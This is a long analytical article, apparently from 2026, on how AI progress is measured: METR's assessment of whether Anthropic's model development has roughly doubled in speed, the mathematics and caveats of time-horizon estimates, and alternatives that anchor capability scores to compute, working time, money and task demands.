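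Whether the first condition is met depends on the scale, since on a chart of hours even steady doubling appears as a large speedup from one year to the next. On the AECI, the data could at least show either that progress meets the condition or that it doesn't. The baseline also matters, because if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, doubling that pace is less dramatic than doubling the fastest pace it had sustained earlier.

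A fixed threshold of 2 can also separate estimates that differ by less than their uncertainty. Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the private version that its central estimate was just below 2 and that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read that version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. With uncertainty this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 isn't meaningful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

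### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of the question so far. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves.

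METR put the break in October 2025 and compared the AECI slope since then with the earlier one. Several analyses of the same trend gave different ratios:

| Analysis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, range across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
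| dprkay, same with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

As Brinsa explains, the confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range therefore indicates how much the benchmark objection matters. A benchmark's average score follows an S-shaped curve if its questions are bunched around a middling difficulty, and something closer to a straight line if they are spread evenly, so the same scores imply different gaps between models depending on the assumption. The lowest ratio, 1.1, would mean that Anthropic's progress has hardly sped up.

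According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that tuning to benchmarks, or a slow period before the break, could have made METR's main estimate too high.

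Unreleased models helped distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe the trend as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after. Later internal models kept improving at the faster rate. Refits by dprkay suggest both a jump and a lasting speedup, since a jump fits the data well but still leaves the later slope more than 1.6 times as steep as the earlier one. The error bars are wide, and dprkay mentions noise as another possible explanation.

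METR based its overall conclusion on other evidence as well as the AECI. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't surprise them. But readers can't check most of the reasons because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts for future models and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

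This is a reasonable commercial motive, but it leaves the public with an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 and the judgement of METR, which has seen more than the public has. That judgement deserves some trust, because METR took no payment beyond free use of the models and kept control of its conclusions. However, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the work, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

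METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR calls this share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it. Their average estimate in informal polls was that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said AI had made it practical to try experiments that people used to skip because each took a day or two to set up.

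The comparison with OpenAI suggests a different cause. In nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up about twofold once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic did so a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistants, which were much weaker in 2024, for OpenAI's speedup that year. Nostalgebraist's account explains the timing well and fits the lower ratio for all developers combined. It can't rule out that AI has since become the main cause, as METR believes, and the evidence that might settle this is largely redacted. METR's account would be favoured if both companies' progress sped up a second time, and nostalgebraist's if it returned to a steady rate.

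The rival explanations also matter for Anthropic's policy, because its second condition is met if AI is plausibly the cause, even without proof. That makes Cotra's conclusion easier to defend. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

Mowshowitz summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further speedup. These returns are the capability that Anthropic gains from additional research work, and they can diminish while progress accelerates. Using a simple model of how labour and computing power combine, Cotra estimates that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace. If so, the pace has doubled because AI supplies much more research labour, and each unit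 of that labour now yields only about a fifth as many AECI points as before.

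## Time horizons: an exponential measured in human working time

The ECI and Anthropic's AECI measure capability in points that have no meaning outside the tests. METR's time horizon is in minutes and hours of human work, so "twice as long" has a plain meaning. It is harder to say what a doubling implies about a model's capability.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's 228 tasks come from three sources. SWAA consists of very short software actions, HCAST supplies most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours, and RE-Bench contains research engineering problems. Every task has written instructions and a program that marks each attempt as a success or failure. Fithian describes the four-step procedure.

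1. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.
2. METR runs each AI model several times on each task and records the successes and failures. The time the model itself takes doesn't count.
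3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its chance of success p on tasks that take people t minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

4. METR reads the horizons off the curve. The log-odds are 0 at a 50% chance of success and about 1.39 at 80%, so

h₅₀ = 2^(α/β) and h₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

A model's log-odds of success fall by β each time the task doubles in length. A model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. A model with α = 3 and β = 0.5 has the same 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is only 9 minutes because its success rate falls more gradually.

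The tasks belong to 79 families, and METR gives tasks in large families less weight because models tend to succeed or fail on related tasks together. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the horizons, so the exponential trend isn't built into them.

### Doubling times

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and showed the horizon doubling faster for recent models. The last model METR added to the Time Horizon 1.1 chart was Claude Mythos, in May 2026. On 20 November it published an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) relays a report, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

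| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

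If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose METR's figures are right for one-minute tasks, but a typical engineer would need twice the recorded time for 16-hour tasks, with the error rising evenly in between on a logarithmic scale. Going from a recorded time of one minute to one of 16 hours would then take 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, so the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, but ErnestScribbler didn't have enough data to test whether it did.

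### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. METR acknowledged in January that even its enlarged collection had few such tasks for the latest models. Suppose a model still succeeds at 60% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in a collection, so that its 50% horizon lies beyond the data. If its log-odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length, the horizon is about 21 hours. If they fall by 0.3, it is about 41 hours. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the fitted slope.

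METR (2026) reported such a case in March. After it corrected a mistake in its regularisation (the penalty on extreme values in the fit), recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less. A penalty that made the curve too flat would have inflated the horizons in this way, because the curve would cross 50% at too long a task length. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. Cotra notes that METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and more often has to guess how long they take people.

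Succeeding on more tasks can shorten a model's estimated horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Counting every short task that Claude Opus 4.6 failed as a success lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. Those failures had flattened the curve, and without them it is steeper and falls to 50% success at a shorter task length. A model can therefore do at least as well as another on every task and still get a shorter horizon, so the ranking of models can be wrong near the limit of the task collection.

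Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The horizon method needs a clear line between success and failure, which somebody has to choose for work like this. A stricter standard would give a shorter horizon for the same work.

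The update also introduces a modelled index, the MCI. Such an index could still compare models after their time horizons become unreliable, but its points would measure human working time only if METR tied them to tasks with known human completion times. Otherwise its units would be open to the same questions as the ECI's.

### Twice the horizon and twice the capability

Hours form a ratio scale, because they have equal units and a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one model's horizon is twice as long as another's. This is a statement about task lengths, but the press often turns it into one about capability. For example, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the original trend as AI getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months.

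METR's corrected time-horizon estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them, made in less than three months, would be greater than all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Multiplying the horizon by a constant and adding another constant would not change this result, because the relative sizes of the gaps would stay the same.

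The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at the bottom of its confidence interval the step is only 25 minutes. But the problem doesn't depend on this estimate, because in any steady exponential each doubling adds as much as everything before it. If minutes are taken literally as amounts of capability, models now gain as much about every four months as in all previous years combined. Few people who use these models would describe the last four months that way. They could be wrong, since users also underrated the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as measured by the ECI, but anyone who takes the minutes literally has to explain why users are wrong here.

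### An exponential in the human times

One proposed explanation is that time horizons grow exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially with task difficulty. For example, someone who tries one combination per second needs up to 17 minutes to open a combination lock with three wheels, 2.8 hours with four, and 28 hours with five. If a machine learns to handle one more wheel each year, its progress in wheels is steady, but its horizon in human working time grows tenfold every year.

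The general argument puts people, models and tasks on one scale. Let d be a task's difficulty, H the ability of the people METR timed, and M the ability of a model. If each unit of difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, then

t = e^(c(d − H)),

where c measures how quickly human times grow with difficulty. A model succeeds half the time at tasks whose difficulty equals its own ability, so its horizon is

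h = e^(c(M − H)).

When M rises by equal amounts each year, h grows by the same factor each year. Timing more able people would shorten every horizon by a constant factor without changing the doubling time. Timing people who slow down more as tasks get harder, which means a larger c, would make the horizon double faster.

Several findings fit this account. Psychologists find that the times people take on tests roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They often model the logarithm of the time as the task's difficulty minus the person's ability or speed, plus a random error. METR saw a similar spread when different people attempted the same task. It also found that its own staff were about ten times as fast as recruited engineers at tasks from METR's code. Most people would hesitate to conclude that the staff were ten times as capable, especially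 since the staff already knew the code.

This evidence shows that differences between people act as multipliers on time. It is weaker evidence about difficulty, because if a model defines difficulty through the logarithm of time, then time grows exponentially with difficulty by definition. Testing the explanation properly requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't use human times. Fithian's analysis comes closest, since it estimates difficulty from the successes and failures of AI models. It finds that difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes. But those difficulties are measured in log-odds, so they depend on the assumption of a logistic curve.

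The percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes also rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of its horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. This pattern depends on how the tasks are spaced, so it isn't independent support, even though the percentage involves no human times. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of the horizon puts roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. If METR had written one task of each whole-hour length from 1 to 100 hours, the percentage would rise roughly in a straight line with the horizon itself.

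The explanation therefore shows that an exponential horizon is compatible with steady gains in ability, but it can't prove that they are steady. Someone could define a task's difficulty as the number of hours it takes, and ability would then grow exponentially by definition. Without a theory that favours one measure of difficulty, the data fit both descriptions.

Defenders of the exponential can reply that working time is a real quantity that employers pay for. A company that hands a model a two-day task saves twice as much labour as one that hands it a one-day task, even if the longer task is only slightly harder. Hours are therefore the natural unit for asking how much paid work a model could take over, and taking the logarithm obscures the labour saved. This is a sound reason to take the exponential seriously as a measure of output, but it concerns the returns from capability to output.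 If ability rises steadily while the value of the work rises exponentially, those returns are increasing, and the exponential does not show whether ability itself is accelerating.

The number of hours also depends on who would otherwise do the work. Given METR's tenfold difference, a task that takes a newcomer a day may take a company's experienced employee less than an hour. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that many developers now have AI agents work on several tasks at once, which further complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

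### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple account of why models fail more often at longer tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life:

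p = 2^(−t/h₅₀).

This is the earlier calculation of step accuracy with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1.5% of it. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

METR's logistic curve can look very similar. The table compares the two curves for a model with a one-hour horizon, with the logistic slope chosen so that they also agree at 80%.

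| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 7% |

The curves separate only on tasks several times as long as the horizon, where METR has the least data for its best models.

On Ord's account, doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate. The chance of a fatal mistake per minute would be 18% for GPT-4, 0.24% for Opus 4.5 and 0.10% for Opus 4.6. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress when measured in minutes of horizon, but less than 1% of the progress between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 when measured by the reduction in failure rate. Both horizon length and failure rate are ratio scales, so having a true zero and equal units doesn't settle which one measures capability.

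If each model has a constant failure rate, as this account assumes, a new model must lengthen the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor. In METR's data, the 50% horizon grew 2.5-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon grew only about 1.4-fold. Opus 4.6 still failed some fairly short tasks while completing many very long ones, which suggests that tasks differ in ways that length doesn't capture, or that the model can recover from mistakes. The estimates are too uncertain for this one comparison to refute the account. A logistic fit with the same slope β for all models also requires the two horizons to grow by the same factor, and Fithian found that it predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

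### How the mix of tasks bends the trend

Short SWAA actions make up about a quarter of METR's tasks, and most of the rest come from HCAST. The percentage of tasks completed starts to rise faster at about the point where models finish the SWAA tasks and move on to HCAST. This could be a real change of pace, but it could also result from combining two different sets of tasks.

Suppose each year's improvement adds one unit to the log-odds of success on short tasks and two on long ones, and that log-odds fall by half a unit each time a task doubles in length. The horizon then doubles twice a year while models are improving on short tasks and four times a year while they are improving on long ones, even though ability rises steadily. One reason to expect such a difference is that small gains in the success rate per step compound over a long task. A fit to the HCAST tasks alone also gave a steeper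 trend in METR's original analysis.

The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes has the opposite effect. Models that cross it gain several doublings for little extra ability, so the trend should look fast there and slow down afterwards. Instead, the horizon grew by 2.1 doublings a year from GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), when the frontier crossed this stretch, and by 3.8 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. Correcting for the flat stretch would therefore make the later speedup larger. It is unclear whether the join or the flat stretch has the larger effect, and a straight line fitted to all the horizons doesn't account for either.

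A small group of tasks can also shift the measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original collection took people between one and four hours, and that most HCAST tasks of roughly that length were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning problems. A company that wanted a longer horizon could train its models on similar problems. In a collection of 228 tasks, 14 tasks account for about six percentage points of the overall success rate, or roughly one doubling of the horizon. Such training could produce real skill at those problems, but the chart would show it as a general ability to do longer tasks.

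### Converting index points into hours

Ho and colleagues related the ECI to the time horizon by fitting a straight line between a model's capability C, on their original scale, and the logarithm of its horizon. They used a random 60% of the models for the fit and the rest to check it. The result, in minutes, is

h = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

One unit of C therefore multiplies the horizon by 40, and a doubling takes 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the public scale. The formula's R-squared is 0.85, which means that it accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 0.62. (FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.)

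| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR's 1.1 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The formula also converts rates of progress into doubling times. Ho and colleagues measured frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, which implies that the horizon doubles every 4.1 months, though they round this up to about five in their main text.

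A close fit between two scores doesn't show that either measures capability in equal units. Both rise with release date, so some correlation is unavoidable. Both also come from fitting logistic curves to success rates, so one would expect a straight line between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon. The scores may also share distortions. Newer and harder tests entered the ECI at about the time that models moved on to METR's longer tasks, so the 2024 speedup in both scores could partly reflect the same change in what researchers were testing.

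Conversions are less reliable for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 corresponds to a C of about 3.7, far above that of any model in the fit, and the formula gives it a 50% horizon of around 125 hours, or about three working weeks. This seems to be at least the right order of magnitude for METR's kind of task, since METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model with a lower score, was about one work week.

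Time horizons are much shorter on companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons converted from the ECI with those that OpenAI and Google report for internal tasks. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If such a gap stayed constant, real work would follow the same exponential about a year and a half later, at the current doubling time. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Part of the gap may come from the conversion. The rest would mean that hours of tidy, automatically graded work and hours of research inside a company can't be treated as the same unit.

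## Scores tied to compute, time, money and task demands

METR's time horizon is measured in the time people needed for the same tasks, a unit that comes from outside the test. Economists of education call this anchoring. They use a test only to rank people, then replace each score with the amount of some outside quantity, such as years of schooling, that usually goes with that score. AI researchers can do the same with capability scores, using computing power, working time or money.

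### Test scores restated as years of schooling

*Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (Cunha, Heckman and Schennach, 2010) examines whether parents' efforts help children more in early or later childhood. This requires comparing gains at different ages, which test scores don't allow because their scales are arbitrary. Using data on 2,207 firstborn white children in the United States, the researchers mainly anchored skills in the years of schooling each child had completed by age 19, so that a gain in skill at any age corresponded to an amount of extra schooling.

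Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, explain the method with an invented example. Suppose that long-term records show how much schooling pupils with each score went on to complete:

| Score | Average schooling completed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 years |
| 11 | 11.1 years |
| 12 | 11.3 years |
| 13 | 12.0 years |

Sally scores 12 and Billy scores 10. A year later, Sally scores 13 and Billy scores 12. Her lead has shrunk from two points to one, but the gap in their expected schooling has grown from 0.3 years to 0.7.

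Bond and Lang applied this to the Peabody tests. Their earlier work had found that the reading gap between Black and white children on these tests could grow or nearly vanish depending on the scale. They had to correct for random error, because a noisy test predicts schooling poorly and so makes every group look close to average. If half of the variation in scores is noise, the predicted gap between two groups is only half the true gap. Before the correction, the gap on the main reading test grew from 0.20 years of schooling in kindergarten to 0.60 in third grade. The correction raised the kindergarten gap to 0.64 years, close to the corrected gap of 0.68 in seventh grade. The apparent growth probably came from greater noise in the early tests.

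Anchoring therefore produced an answer where bounds based only on order had not, but the answer is about schooling. Bond and Lang compare this with temperature, where equal increases correspond to equal increases in energy but not in how pleasant the weather feels. Cunha and colleagues also note that different anchors generally scale the same skill differently.

The units are also specific to a period. If a government starts an effective programme for all weak readers in second grade, children with low kindergarten scores will complete more schooling than such children used to. The kindergarten gap will then shrink on the anchored scale, even though no kindergartner reads any better. An anchored score also predicts later outcomes rather than measuring what a child can do now. For example, a five-year-old's score might predict earnings of $85,000 at age 45.

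An AI developer that anchored its scores to the hours of work its models saved in 2025 would face the same problem, because a model with the same score could save more hours once people had better software and more practice. The developer would also have far less data than Bond and Lang, who knew how much schooling 3,853 children had completed.

### Capability measured in computing power

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has a true zero and equal units. Ho and colleagues related it to their capability index, the forerunner of the public ECI, with the equation

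C = k ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, and b is higher for models with better algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The results were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.39 units of capability, or about 9 points on the public ECI scale.

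This apparent law of diminishing returns from compute to capability depends on how the index assigns numbers to the models. With b set to zero, the table shows two ways to renumber C without changing the order.

| Training compute | C | e^(C/k) | e^(2C/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Gain per extra unit of compute, from one step to the next | Falls tenfold | Stays the same | Rises tenfold |

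All three columns describe the same models and fit the data equally well. Capability can also be converted to a time horizon. Combining this equation with Ho and colleagues' conversion implies that the horizon grows in proportion to F^0.62, so ten times the compute gives about four times the horizon.

The equation can also express capability gaps as amounts of compute. At k = 0.168, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 equals the gain a developer would get from about 500 times as much compute with unchanged algorithms and data. This multiple is easy to interpret, but it measures how much compute it takes to produce a capability rather than how valuable the capability is. It is also very uncertain, ranging from about 190 with the highest of the three estimates of k to about 6,300 with the lowest.

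### The same capability for less compute

Like other comparisons of inputs, the claim that a given level of capability takes less compute each year doesn't depend on the numbering.

Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 units a year among models at the frontier. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. Across the three Llama families, the estimates and their confidence intervals ran from 1 to 50. The claim that the required compute fell depends only on the order of the index scores, but this estimate of the rate also depends on their spacing, because it assumes that C rises linearly with ln F, with the same slope k at every level.

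A more direct method is to look for models that reach the same level with less and less compute. This avoids that assumption, but there are few models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by Anson Ho, the first author of the capability index study, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

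Less extreme estimates still differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a yearly factor of about 60 by comparing models that used the least compute so far to reach each capability level. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version objects that this result is mostly due to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. In his February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval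 from 2 to 50.

Some of this disagreement arises because the factor depends on the level of capability. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which underlies today's models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Changing the numbers assigned to these performance levels would not change either ratio, but no single ratio describes the improvement at both levels.

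The rate of progress can depend on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. All of them gain a fixed twofold advantage from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, but it grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. This growth requires no new inventions, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with compute.

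Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1 times a year, by extrapolating their results to 2023 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to Transformers and better balancing model size with training data. The 2023 compute budget was several orders of magnitude larger than those in their experiments, where the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. They also didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks may explain most of the progress.

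Estimates of efficiency also depend on which compute researchers count. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used 3% of its compute. If researchers leave out the compute that went into the large model, distillation looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Leaving it out is right only for someone who already has the large model.

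Estimates of how much progress comes from extra compute also differ. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year. In Ho and colleagues' equation, that growth adds about 6 ECI points a year, and better algorithms and data add about 7. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a much larger share to compute. Over the period it covers, compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But it finds that developers' private methods can change the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Ho and colleagues include such methods in b, so the estimates may differ partly because they define algorithmic progress differently.

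### Time saved

A model's output can also be measured in working time or money. In a randomised study, researchers randomly choose the tasks on which people may use AI, then compare how long tasks take with and without that permission. The result is a ratio of times, so it supports claims such as "developers finished these tasks 20% faster with AI". Comparing studies of an older and a newer model shows how much extra output the upgrade brought.

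In METR's randomised studies, software developers went from being about 20% slower with AI to about 20% faster, though the later figure comes with many caveats. Over roughly the same period, time horizons grew from about one hour to about five. Developers' productivity with AI, relative to working without it, therefore rose by about half while the horizon grew fivefold. Whether this shows diminishing returns from capability to output depends on the scale used for capability. If capability is measured in hours of horizon, two studies can't show whether the returns are rising or falling, because they provide only one gain, with no second gain to compare it to.

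Bottlenecks can hide a large improvement. If writing code takes up half of a developer's day and AI makes it ten times as fast, the developer finishes the whole day's work only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant code would only double the pace, unless AI also helped with the other half. A study that times only coding tasks would therefore overstate the effect on the company, while one that measures total output could understate how much the model improved. Who takes part also affects the results, since developers who depend on AI may refuse to join a study that sometimes takes it away.

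Records of ordinary work avoid that problem but lack a comparison group. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which they merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. AI probably contributed to this increase, but a change in the team, or a phase of the project that called for larger pieces of code, could have had the same effect.

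### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. It contains 240 projects of known market value from 23 fields. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%.

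Fable 5.2 completed about 16 times as many projects as the best agent had a year earlier, and that ratio is meaningful. The results can also tie ECI scores to project completion. The best ECI score was about 150 in October 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* gives 169 for Astra and 174 for Fable 5.2. The share of projects completed rose by about 18 percentage points over the first 19 ECI points and by about 20 over the next 5. The return in completed projects per ECI point therefore appears to have increased steeply.

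This comparison is rough, because the agent with the best result in 2025 wasn't necessarily built on the model with the best ECI score, and results depend on how much compute an agent may use per attempt. Like any percentage score, the count also rises quickly wherever many projects happen to have similar difficulty. That weakness doesn't matter to someone who wants to buy those 240 projects, because they care about the number of acceptable results.

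Weighting projects by price gives a different measure. Suppose nine projects are worth $100 each and a tenth is worth $5,100. An agent that completes only the nine small ones has done 90% of the projects but 15% of the work by value. Each point of a price-weighted score would represent the same amount of money, but only at the prices of the year when freelancers did the work. If agents can produce an acceptable logo for a few dollars, clients will soon stop paying $100 for one.

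### Prices and revenue

The price of using a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score can fall because models have become more efficient, chips have become cheaper or sellers have cut their profits. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites *Price of Progress*, which tries to separate these causes. It considers only open models, which many companies can offer, to limit the effect of competition on prices. It then divides out the fall in hardware prices, leaving an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year. Like the estimates based on training compute, this estimate needs only a ranking of models. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that it is based on two benchmarks and a small group of open models over a short period.

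A developer's revenue supports a statement about returns without any capability score. If a company spends ten times as much on training and earns three times as much, its returns in dollars are diminishing. A rise in revenue is much weaker evidence of how much output rises with capability, because revenue also depends on adoption and competition. If a developer left its model unchanged for a year while its number of customers doubled, it would earn twice as much from the same capability. If two rivals then released equally good models, prices and revenue could fall even though customers were getting more work done.

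Changing prices make even total output hard to state as one number. Suppose AI systems produce 100 logos at $100 each in one year and 1,000 logos at $5 each in the next. Valued at the old price, output has grown tenfold, but revenue has halved from $10,000 to $5,000. These figures measure the amount of work done and what clients paid for it, not how much more capable the models became.

The amount customers would pay for a better model comes closer to measuring its worth. If a company would pay an extra $1,000 a month for an upgrade, the upgrade is worth that much to it, but that value may reflect the strength of the company's competitors. When companies compete for a large contract, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot.

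### Scales built from the demands of tasks

Another way to give scores a meaning outside the test is to describe what each task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) rates test questions on more than a dozen kinds of demand, including attention, verbal comprehension and knowledge. GPT-4o assigned each question a level for each demand, using written rubrics that describe the levels. The researchers compared its ratings with people's and also tried two other language models as raters.

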